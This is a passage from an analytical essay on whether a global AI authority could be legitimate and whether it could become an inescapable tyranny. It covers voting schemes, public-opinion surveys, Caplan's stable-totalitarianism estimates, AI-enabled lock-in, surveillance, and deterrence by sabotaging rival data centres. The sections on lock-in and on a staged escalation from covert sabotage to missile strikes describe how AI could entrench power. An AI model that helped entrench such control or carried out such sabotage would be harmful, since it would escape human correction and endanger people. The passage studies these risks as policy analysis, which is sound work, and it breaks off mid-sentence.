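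Building a copy of someone else's frontier model is probably an expensive way to gain this influence. The Netherlands has no leading AI company, but Washington has had to negotiate with it over exports to China because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. Few countries have anything so hard to replace. More could afford laboratories to test foreign models and engineers who can tell whether another country is keeping its promises. These would make a state harder to mislead in negotiations and agreements easier to verify. India's AI mission set aside about 20 crore rupees for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2 per cent of its budget.

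## What would give a global AI authority the right to rule?

A government that joined a global AI authority might receive an order it thought was wrong, such as a ban on a training run that its own experts considered safe. If the government obeyed only because it feared sanctions, the authority would have power over it but perhaps no right to rule it.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. It can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. If an institution has the right to rule, people have a moral reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken.

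### The moral case and what it leaves out

Coeckelbergh (2024) argues in *The case for global governance of AI* that people have a responsibility to make AI benefit humanity as a whole, and that they can fully meet it only by acting together because AI's effects cross borders. He also considers a version based on Hobbes, in which nations race without regard to safety until a global authority restrains them, just as people would fight without a government. He doesn't think the case depends on this, since some countries already regulate AI, but national rules do nothing for people who happen to live elsewhere. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence either. He worries that talk of it gives more power to people like Sam Altman, who build the technology and also offer to solve the problems it creates.

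Coeckelbergh gives a good reason for governments to cooperate, but a duty to deal with a danger does not establish who may give the orders. When people object that states should not hand over power, he repeats that somebody must deal with the risks. That does not show that any particular body may bind those who disagree. He cites aviation and nuclear technology as proof that global rules are possible, but the agencies in those fields get their authority mainly from treaties that states chose to join.

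He also points out that codes of AI ethics from around the world look surprisingly alike. This is some evidence of shared values, but two governments can both endorse safety and still disagree about whether a 1 per cent risk of disaster is acceptable.

### Does it have to be a democracy?

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, thought that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) and related work, he argued that citizens have little control over foreign policy even in well-established democracies, because the issues are complicated and remote from their lives, and that they would have even less over a global body, where officials mostly bargain with one another. Dahl accepted that such bodies might be worth having, but wanted people to count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage.

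AI makes his argument stronger. A global inspectorate would handle technical secrets that most voters could not see and few could judge.

Other theorists reply that national control is not fully democratic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniele Archibugi's phrase "democratic schizophrenia" to describe states that behave democratically at home and undemocratically abroad. A Kenyan has no vote on what an American laboratory may build, even if it endangers Kenya. David Held therefore proposed a global parliament.

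Dahl's argument is persuasive against the claim that a global AI authority would be democratic in the way Denmark is. It does less to show that the authority would have no right to rule. Courts and central banks in democratic countries also make binding decisions with little direct control by voters, and most people accept them. But an elected parliament can usually change a central bank's powers, and the world has no such parliament.

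The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object that people tend to judge AI governance by its results and overlook how it makes decisions. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on their work to argue that it may matter a great deal which type of body adopts AI rules and what gives it the authority. A panel of experts might write excellent safety rules, but people who never authorised the panel could treat its rules as advice. Erman and Furendal conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks legitimacy. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy, so their conclusion will not persuade someone who thinks that preventing a catastrophe is enough to make an authority legitimate.

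### Justice without a world sovereign

Even an authority that kept everyone safe would have to decide who got access to chips and the most capable models. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, argues that people everywhere have duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights, but that duties of economic fairness hold only between people who live under the same coercive laws, which the state makes in their name. On this view, without a world sovereign, countries are free to bargain over anything beyond the basic duties.

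If Nagel is right, justice does not entitle poor countries to a fair share of AI's benefits as long as governments only negotiate with one another. It would entitle them to a fair share if an authority began to impose laws on people everywhere in those people's name. Nagel also expected that global institutions would probably begin as unjust arrangements that suited the most powerful countries, and that demands for fairness would come later. An AI authority might therefore have power well before it had the right to rule.

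Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), reject this sharp division and argue that bodies such as the World Trade Organization can owe people more than humanitarian aid without being world states. This seems right for AI. If an authority could cut off a country's supply of chips, people there would have good reason to demand fair treatment, whether or not anyone called the authority sovereign.

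### A less demanding standard

Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard that falls between full democracy and the mere consent of governments. They reject three simpler tests:

- **Consent of states.** Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to consent would also give tyrants a veto.
- **Consent of democratic states.** Weak countries often cannot afford to refuse, as with membership of the WTO. Officials make many decisions that voters never see, and people in undemocratic countries have no say at all.
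- **Global democracy.** The world has no shared public debate, and many countries lack the free press and fair elections that it would need.

In their own standard, the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights is normally necessary but not sufficient. An institution must also meet these criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights.
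- **Comparative benefit.** It provides benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its declared goals and procedures.
- **Openness to criticism.** It gives outsiders enough information to check the other criteria, and revises its goals in response to what they find.

An AI authority might well satisfy the test of comparative benefit, because the alternative may be private control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates forms of AI governance from "strong" to "failing". It gives the lowest rating for legitimacy when private actors exercise something like governmental power without answering to the people affected.

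Openness would be much harder to achieve, because the public could not read an inspector's report on a dangerous model without learning secrets that might help someone build another. The authority could publish its rules, votes and penalties and let independent auditors see the rest in confidence, but most people would then have to trust the auditors.

Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies like the WTO, which do not claim a monopoly of force. They offer the standard only "for the time being", because such institutions are new and people still disagree about what these institutions should do. The standard could justify an AI regulator that relied on national governments to carry out its decisions. An authority with its own troops, or one that no country could leave, would need a stronger justification.

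### Counting the votes

Members would also have to agree on how much each vote should count. The table covers a hypothetical authority made up of China, India, the United States and Kenya, in which each government casts all its country's votes together. The population and income figures are for about 2020 and come from an opinion study, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024). India has since overtaken China in population.

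| Country | Population (millions) | One state, one vote | One person, one vote | Weighted by square root of population | Weighted by economic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,439 | 25% | 44.9% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| India | 1,380 | 25% | 43.1% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| United States | 331 | 25% | 10.3% | 18.1% | 54.1% |
| Kenya | 54 | 25% | 1.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% |

If each state has one vote, a Kenyan counts for as much as 27 Chinese people. Giving states votes in proportion to their population removes that advantage, but then Kenya can never affect a majority decision, because any two of the three larger countries can win without it and none of them can win with only Kenya's help. For the same reason, the United States, with 10 per cent of the votes, is as likely to cast the deciding vote as China, with 45 per cent. If votes were instead proportional to the square root of population, Kenya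 would have four times as many, but it still could not affect the outcome.

Votes based on economic output would let the United States decide everything by itself. If decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, China and the United States would each have a veto, and India and Kenya would not matter.

The European Union requires a majority of both states and people. If a global AI authority did the same with simple majorities, any three of these four countries could pass a decision and no two could, so Kenya would have as much influence as China. But the other three could outvote the United States on its own laboratories, so it would probably refuse to join.

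However votes were counted, China's government would be voting for 1.4 billion people who had not freely elected it. Members of a directly elected world parliament might side with like-minded foreigners instead of their own governments, but choosing them would require free elections in countries that do not hold them.

### Forethought's coalition of democracies

Forethought thinks the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, and it tentatively proposes how to run such a project. Several democratic governments, rather than a company, should lead the project and share control of it. Each would have a fixed number of votes that broadly reflected its size, and the arrangement would be temporary. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

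Sharing control is meant to stop one leader from taking over. Forethought supposes that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would have to act together to seize the project, the chance that all four have them is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the leaders' impulses are independent, but a war or an economic crisis could make several governments more authoritarian at once. In the comments on a forum version of Forethought's note, MacAskill and rosehadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), one reader stressed the need to guard against failures that happen together. Another pointed out that nobody has tested democratic government where officials could gain so much power so quickly.

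Forethought wants each country's votes to be fixed because, if votes depended on population, a country might use advanced technology to increase its population very rapidly, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote everyone else. It concedes that fixed votes could become very unfair over time. The UN Security Council illustrates this risk, since India still has none of its five permanent seats.

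The temporary mandate follows the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Its interim agreement of 1964 gave the American member about 61 per cent of the votes, and the permanent agreement that replaced it in the early 1970s limited any member to 40 per cent. The United States gave up control, but it needed other countries to use the satellites and build ground stations. A project that already dominated the world would not need such partners, and nobody could force it to renegotiate.

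The most controversial proposal is to leave out most of the world. Forethought lists eight countries as especially likely to take part: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have about 750 million people, or 9 per cent of humanity. If the project became a world government, the other 91 per cent would live under it without a vote. Many of them live in democracies, such as Brazil and South Africa.

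Forethought gives three reasons for accepting this. The first is that the United States is unlikely to share power with the whole world, and pressing it to do so might lead it to go ahead alone. This is a serious practical argument, but it shows only that the coalition may be the best arrangement available.

Its next argument is that a good future needs a variety of moral views, and that most of the gain comes from moving beyond a single ruler. Going from one person to a hundred million increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold. But the same reasoning would allow the coalition to take the vote away from nine-tenths of its own citizens, since that would also cut the number represented tenfold. People who live under an authority want a say in what it does to them, however many views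 it already represents.

Forethought also fears that a global democracy would be more open to authoritarian rule. It cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people approved of their own country being run by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the coalition's eight likely members. The figures appear to come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which covered 24 countries. Support ranged from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India, with a median of 31 per cent, the same as Forethought's figure for the eight. The 64 per cent therefore probably reflects India's large population more than a general difference between the coalition and other countries.

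The figure for India would still matter if everyone in the world had an equal vote. However, Pew Research Center asked about people's own countries, not a world government. When it asked an open question about how to improve democracy, no more than 1 per cent in any country suggested replacing it with an undemocratic system. Support for authoritarian rule was also substantial within the coalition, at 38 per cent among Americans under 30 and 47 per cent among poorer Britons.

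### What people say they want

Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly assigned people in each country to read different descriptions of a world government. Some read only the words "world government". Others read that it would be democratic, with people represented "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". Another version gave it the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Some groups read a combination.

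| Description of the world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

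Because people were randomly assigned to read different descriptions of a world government, the results are good evidence that the description changed their answers. Describing the government as democratic, or as limited in purpose, raised support by more than 15 percentage points when each country was weighted equally. The results also contradict the common claim that people almost everywhere reject world government.

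The United States, which a global AI authority would need more than any other country, was the exception. Its public was the least willing, with 70 per cent opposed to a world government described without details and 55 per cent opposed to one that was both democratic and limited to global issues. Support was generally higher in countries that were poorer, less free or less powerful.

Sixty-nine per cent favoured a democratic world government for global issues, but 28 points of that came from people who only "somewhat" supported it. The survey offered no neutral answer, which may have pushed some undecided people into mild support, though they could skip the question. China and India have about two-thirds of the population of the 17 countries, so the population-weighted figures depend heavily on the roughly 2,300 respondents there.

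The surveys did not cover AI. Recent polls have covered AI's risks and national safety rules, which is a different question from whether a global body should be able to overrule a government. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but many of them might want an American agency to set those standards.

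In a Politico poll the same month, reported by Vesti.az, 45 to 51 per cent of people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States wanted to slow AI down because of its risks, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted more powerful models. Trump voters were also divided, with 44 per cent in favour of slowing down and 40 per cent saying that the United States must not fall behind. People can worry about AI without disliking it, and the mood varies between countries. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

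Polls can show whether people believe an institution has the right to rule, but not whether they are correct. Ghassim found in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* that most people in the same 17 countries did not think global governance was very undemocratic. Many scholars think it is, and if Dahl was right, most of the public is mistaken.

Polls about a general idea are also weak evidence of whether people would accept a particular institution once they knew its powers and drawbacks. In late 2004, about seven in ten people in France and the Netherlands told EU pollsters they favoured a European constitution. The following spring, both countries held referendums on an actual text, and 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected it.

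## Could a global AI authority become a tyranny that no one can escape?

French and Dutch voters could reject the European constitution and go on living much as before, but people under a global AI authority might not always have that choice. Such an authority could begin with good rules and honest officials and come under worse leadership a generation later. By then it might control the technology its opponents would need to remove it, and they would have no foreign country to flee to or ask for help.

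### From Kant to Caplan

Kant was condemning a world ruler with arbitrary power when he warned of a "soulless despotism", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He wrote that such a despotism would end "in the graveyard of freedom". His highest political ideal was still a world republic of free and equal citizens, although he thought it out of reach in his own time.

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had escaped from Nazi Germany, objected to any single world power. In a 1957 essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, she called the idea of one force holding all the means of violence "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". She thought such a force would also end politics, which depends on different peoples limiting one another. She did not trust elections to prevent atrocities either. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she imagined a highly organised humanity deciding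 by majority vote that it would be better off without some of its members.

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan tries to explain why a world tyranny might last by asking what ended the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, which had no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened only under successors who no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan denies that economic failure forced the change, because both regimes were very secure while millions of their people starved.

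He thinks the successors lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind and may become weak enough for foreigners to overthrow. Officials in a totalitarian world state would have no freer country to compare it with, and the state could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

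Caplan's evidence comes from only a few regimes, and some of it is ambiguous. North Korea has survived since 1948 beside a much richer South Korea, and its rulers use foreign threats to justify their power. Caplan himself cites George Orwell's suggestion that hostile totalitarian states help keep one another in power. A world tyranny would have no foreign rivals to endanger it, but it also could not use them to justify its rule.

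Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand:

- 5 per cent overall
- 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall
- 25 per cent if the number falls to one

If the last two cases were the only possibilities, these figures would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. Caplan admits the estimates involve guesswork. He also wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

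*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, also describes the danger as unlikely but worth studying. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competitors, internal resistance, and political and social change. *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum version of the same study, describes "multiple unlikely steps". A world authority with its own armed forces would shorten this process, because anyone who captured it would already have the whole world under one command.

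### What AI would add

Watching a population used to take many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, and relied on even more informants. An AI system could read every message and listen to every call for much less money.

Caplan doubted that better surveillance alone would make tyranny last longer. He observed that after Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep people afraid. The greater threat to the regime came from secret doubters inside the ruling party, and he speculated that brain scans might one day expose them. An AI that analysed everything officials wrote might expose some of them sooner, though officials would presumably learn to hide their doubts in their writing.

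AI could also make rulers less dependent on the loyalty of soldiers and officials. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting nearby did not fire on them. The East German government fell within weeks. If drones and automated systems had carried out its orders, fewer people could have refused. A global authority that could remotely disable a country's advanced chips might not even need drones, because a few officials could cripple that country's economy.

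The third danger is lock-in, in which a political arrangement becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make it technically possible to preserve such an arrangement for millions of years. People forget, change their minds and die, so institutions drift from their founders' aims. An institution run by AI could store its aims digitally, keep many copies and correct any errors in them. It could also keep copies of the AI systems that interpreted those aims, and restore them if later versions interpreted the aims differently.

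This would remove the succession problem that Caplan thinks ended Stalinism and Maoism. But Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in is feasible, and their argument depends on demanding conditions. Developers would have to know how to make AI reliably pursue the intended aims, and the institution would need enough power to defend itself against everyone else. The same methods could preserve good arrangements, such as a ban on torture, though even a well-meant constitution could stop later generations from correcting its mistakes.

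### Bostrom's surveillance remedy

Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon", a surveillance system for a world in which almost anyone could cause mass destruction. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send the police. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

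Bostrom gave the surveillance tag its Orwellian name on purpose. He warned that despots could abuse such a system and that a harmful ideology might take over a world government, leaving no one able to try an alternative. He treated protection from new technologies as a substantial reason for surveillance and global governance, but only in proportion to the chance that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay that criticised his remedy, said that Bostrom had discussed its drawbacks and would agree that the danger of totalitarianism was enormous.

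A global AI authority would need something close to the freedom tag, a wearable device that monitors everyone constantly, only if people could build a dangerous model on a laptop. As long as building one takes a huge data centre, inspectors can monitor those centres and leave everyone else alone.

### Thiel and the politics of fear

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, thinks fear of catastrophe could lead to tyranny. In the first part of an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he accepts that nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI weapons are serious dangers. He considers a totalitarian world government an equally serious danger, and an irreversible one. He thinks people leave it off their lists of dangers because it is their unspoken solution to the others.

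Thiel often expresses this fear through the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a false saviour and the world's last tyrant. In the second part of the Hoover Institution interview, he discusses two early twentieth-century stories in which such a figure takes over the world, although neither author properly explains how. Thiel's explanation is that the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer "peace and safety" in return for power. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, the new state would have to monitor "every keystroke", and people who disliked it would have nowhere else to go.

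Thiel and Sam Wolfe develop the argument in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay in the religious magazine First Things. They recall *One World or None*, a 1946 propaganda film that presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a choice between life and death. They also discuss the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. Thiel and Wolfe change the film's choice to "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and answer "Neither", because they hope that new technology will open a third way.

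Their second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, 2026), is more theological. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and likens the theologian Hans Küng's plan for a shared global ethic to the Antichrist's promise of peace.

Thiel accepts some international cooperation. He thinks ending world trade is unrealistic, and wants people who are sceptical of free trade to negotiate trade treaties. He also argues that stopping technological growth would itself be dangerous, because people who compete for a fixed amount of wealth become nastier and their politics becomes more autocratic.

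His general worry has some historical support. After a fire at the German parliament in February 1933, Hitler's government blamed the communists and suspended basic civil liberties the next day. But Hitler was seizing power at home, not handing it to a foreign body. Fear has been much less effective at persuading governments to give up power to one another. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the Baruch Plan while the memory of Hiroshima was fresh, and the alarm over AI in September 2026 produced no new authority.

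Thiel also argues that people should worry more about world government because so few of them do. This neglect is a good reason to study the danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is large.

### His interests and his opponents

Thiel's conclusion suits his investments, since, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Palantir and the AI companies he has backed benefit from light regulation. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* finds it ironic that a critic of surveillance states co-founded a company that helps the Trump administration with surveillance. These are good reasons to check his argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Kant and Arendt had similar fears without a financial interest in technology companies.

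A more serious criticism is that Thiel leaves no room for any regulation. Lichtenberg reports that he calls climate activists and AI safety researchers "legionnaires" of the Antichrist, who are unknowingly helping to build a tyranny. Lichtenberg argues that if this were true, nobody could discuss AI regulation in good faith. Even a sensible rule requiring companies to test their models would count as a step towards the end of the world.

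This criticism applies more to Thiel's labels than to everything he has said. In the Hoover interviews, he leaves room for limited agreements. Lichtenberg also presents the second First Things essay as a portrait of a technology regulator, but the essay mentions AI only in a list of dangers that frighten young people.

Even so, Thiel offers no way to tell an honest warning from an excuse for seizing power. A sincere scientist and a would-be dictator might both say that AI could kill everyone and that governments must act together. To tell them apart, people would have to examine the evidence for the danger and the powers each wanted. A request for independent tests would deserve a different answer from a request for permanent emergency powers.

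Some Christians, including Thiel, also want a strong political power to hold the Antichrist back. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, the Austrian theologian Palaver (2025) replies by drawing on René Girard, Thiel's former teacher, who saw great danger in a new union of church and state. A government that considered itself the last defence against evil might be as hard to restrain as the one it was fighting.

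### Would the world be safer without an authority?

Refusing to create a global authority would not remove the danger of tyranny, because the winner of an uncontrolled AI race might also be able to rule everyone else. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. He also thought modern communications would stop the first country to make an AI breakthrough from keeping it to itself long enough to subdue the others.

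If Caplan is right about breakthroughs, a race is unlikely to produce a world tyrant, and a new authority would add to the danger of tyranny. If AI speeds up research so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive, an authority that prevented the race might make tyranny less likely.

Supporters of an AI authority can also reply that it would not be a world government. An agency that licensed large training runs would not control courts, newspapers or taxes, and the world would still have nearly two hundred countries. Officials in an unfree country could see that people elsewhere lived better, a comparison that Caplan thinks badly damaged communism. He estimates that the risk is 250 times higher if the number of countries falls to one than if it does not fall at all. But he also warns that countries can give up a surprising amount of sovereignty while remaining independent in name.

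Dividing power would be another safeguard. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argued that people need protection from both anarchy and an all-powerful ruler, and that a union can provide it if its members restrain one another. *Bounding Superpowers*, which he wrote with Singh, also defends divided power. In an AI authority, one body might inspect data centres and another decide whether to close them, while national governments carried out the closures and an independent court heard appeals. Anyone trying to misuse the authority would then have to take control of several institutions.

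The early United States guarded against tyranny partly by dividing military force between the federal government and the states. In 1788 James Madison reassured critics of the new constitution that a federal army could have at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers and would face state militias of nearly half a million. The arrangement prevented a military dictatorship, but it did not settle whether a state could leave, and the Civil War, which began in 1861, killed more than 600,000 people. AI could also undo this balance, because a central authority with thousands of autonomous weapons would need few soldiers, so control over the AI systems themselves would have to be divided too.

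Requiring three bodies to approve every shutdown would also make the authority slower, because any of them could delay an urgent one. An authority might reasonably let inspectors pause a training run for a few days without further approval, but require much wider agreement for a lasting ban.

### Would a narrow mandate stay narrow?

Caplan describes how a narrow agency might grow. Governments that found separate environmental treaties too slow might sign a single treaty covering everything, and then put economic pressure on countries that stayed out. Since environmental rules affect farming, transport and industry, the agency enforcing them would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. He thinks this would make a world government substantially more likely, though not inevitable.

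Members sometimes widen an agency's powers on purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could at first establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who was responsible. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, over Russian objections, to let it identify the attackers, though it still cannot punish anyone.

Courts can also widen a power without changing its wording. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court decided that this power covered Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than his quota, even though he wanted the extra for his own farm. The judges reasoned that many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. An AI court might similarly decide that many small training runs were dangerous together, even if each was harmless on its own.

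Technical progress could widen an AI authority's reach even if nobody wanted it to have more power. Suppose an agency must prevent anyone from building a model with a certain dangerous ability, and that building one at first takes 10²⁶ calculations, which only a few large data centres could do. If better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year, building the model would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ calculations after ten years. A single chip that did 10¹⁵ calculations a second could finish in about 20 days. The agency's legal task would be the same, but it would have to monitor individual computers.

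A treaty could prevent this by denying the agency any power over computers below a fixed size, or by ending its powers unless members voted to renew them. But the dangerous ability would then spread once it became cheap enough. The agency would have given the world some years to prepare defences, but not permanent safety. So the agency's mandate can stay narrow only if its members accept that some dangers will eventually fall outside it.

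The risk of tyranny also depends on whether the agency would build powerful AI itself, much as the Atomic Development Authority was to lead atomic research. If it did, and forbade everyone else to catch up, it would have the world's best AI and no competitors. It might then no longer need national governments to enforce its decisions. An inspectorate that only examined other people's models, and depended on national governments for money and police, would have far less opportunity to seize power.

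### Comparing the two risks

An illustrative calculation can make the trade-off clearer. Suppose that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.5 per cent without a global authority and 0.1 per cent with one, but that the authority adds a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. If C is the harm of a catastrophe and T the harm of tyranny, the authority is worth having when

(0.5 − 0.1)C > 0.2T

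which means that T must be less than 2C. The authority is therefore worth having unless the tyranny would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

Over a century at these yearly rates, the chance of catastrophe would be 39 per cent without the authority and 9 per cent with it, but the authority would raise the chance of tyranny from zero to 17 per cent.

The answer also changes quickly with the assumptions:

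| Catastrophe risk without the authority | Catastrophe risk with it | Added risk of tyranny | Worth having unless tyranny is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 times as bad |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 13 times as bad |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | half as bad |

The 0.03 per cent in the second row is roughly Caplan's 25 per cent spread evenly over a thousand years. A world state would probably exist for only part of that period, so the yearly risk while it existed would be higher. But an agency limited to AI might be less dangerous than the world state he had in mind. In the last row the authority barely reduces the danger, a possibility Thiel raises when he imagines a world government whose AI goes wrong anyway.

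Nobody knows any of these numbers. The world has never had an AI catastrophe on this scale or a global authority of this kind, so there is no record from which to estimate the risks. They would also change as AI improved, and would depend on who ran the authority and what it was allowed to do. It is even unclear whether an authority would raise or lower the risk of tyranny, because a race without one could also end with a single ruler. If the race is more likely to end that way, the authority reduces the risks of both tyranny and catastrophe, and there is no trade-off between them.

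People also disagree about how bad the harms would be. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but he notes that a future tyranny might use drugs or genetic engineering to make its subjects content instead of terrorising them. Some people would consider that much less bad, and others worse. "Catastrophe" also covers very different harms. A permanent tyranny could easily be more than twice as bad as a disaster that killed 15 per cent of people, because humanity could recover from the disaster. It is much harder to argue that tyranny would be more than twice as bad as a disaster that killed everyone.

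## Can the dangers be contained by agreements that leave states sovereign?

Governments would not have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of tyranny if they could contain AI's dangers without creating an authority above themselves. Proposals range from a threat that needs no treaty to a worldwide halt on large training runs.

| Proposal | Who decides? | Who inspects? | Who can punish? | Can a state leave? |
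|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Each great power, for itself | Mainly spies | Any state able to attack a data centre | There is nothing to leave, and the threat remains |
| Treaty halting superintelligence (MIRI draft) | The United States and China, each with a veto | A technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors | The two powers, and any member in an emergency | Yes, after a year's notice and giving up its large chip clusters |
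| Certification of countries | A common body sets standards; governments write the laws | The body audits governments | Certified countries, by refusing trade | Yes, at the cost of that trade |
| Joint laboratory | A council of members | Members' own staff, inside the laboratory | The council, by withholding access | Usually |
| Overlapping bodies | The members of each body | It varies | Mostly governments that control markets or chips | Yes, one body at a time |

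### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, and either would threaten the other powers' survival. They would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and contends that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

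The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what a rival was training. Hackers or bribed employees might then secretly sabotage the training run. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable the data centre's cooling or power supply, with missiles as a last resort. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

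Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this stand-off safer by explaining in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. They also think the threat of attack would encourage countries to accept inspections, because a country could avoid an attack by showing that its data centre only ran services for customers.

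*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence would require each side to see the other's projects clearly enough and be sufficiently able to sabotage them. Governments have not agreed which training run would justify an attack, and spies might miss a breakthrough that came from a better algorithm rather than a bigger data center. *Against racing to AGI* adds that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missiles and make any crisis much more dangerous.

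Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has mostly just delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stand-off they describe to last for decades. The stand-off creates no higher authority, but a country that does not build a data centre for fear of attack has lost some practical sovereignty.

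### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has argued for a treaty for several years. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing used to train a model, with an agency to enforce it. In September 2026, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning in a Time magazine article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Miotti had made the case more fully that June in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, which proposes that each member ban superintelligence at home and deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

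Supporters present such a ban as a defence of sovereignty. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that a technology nobody could control would strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. It proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition. In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back such a ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

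The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has written out a whole treaty. The draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would:

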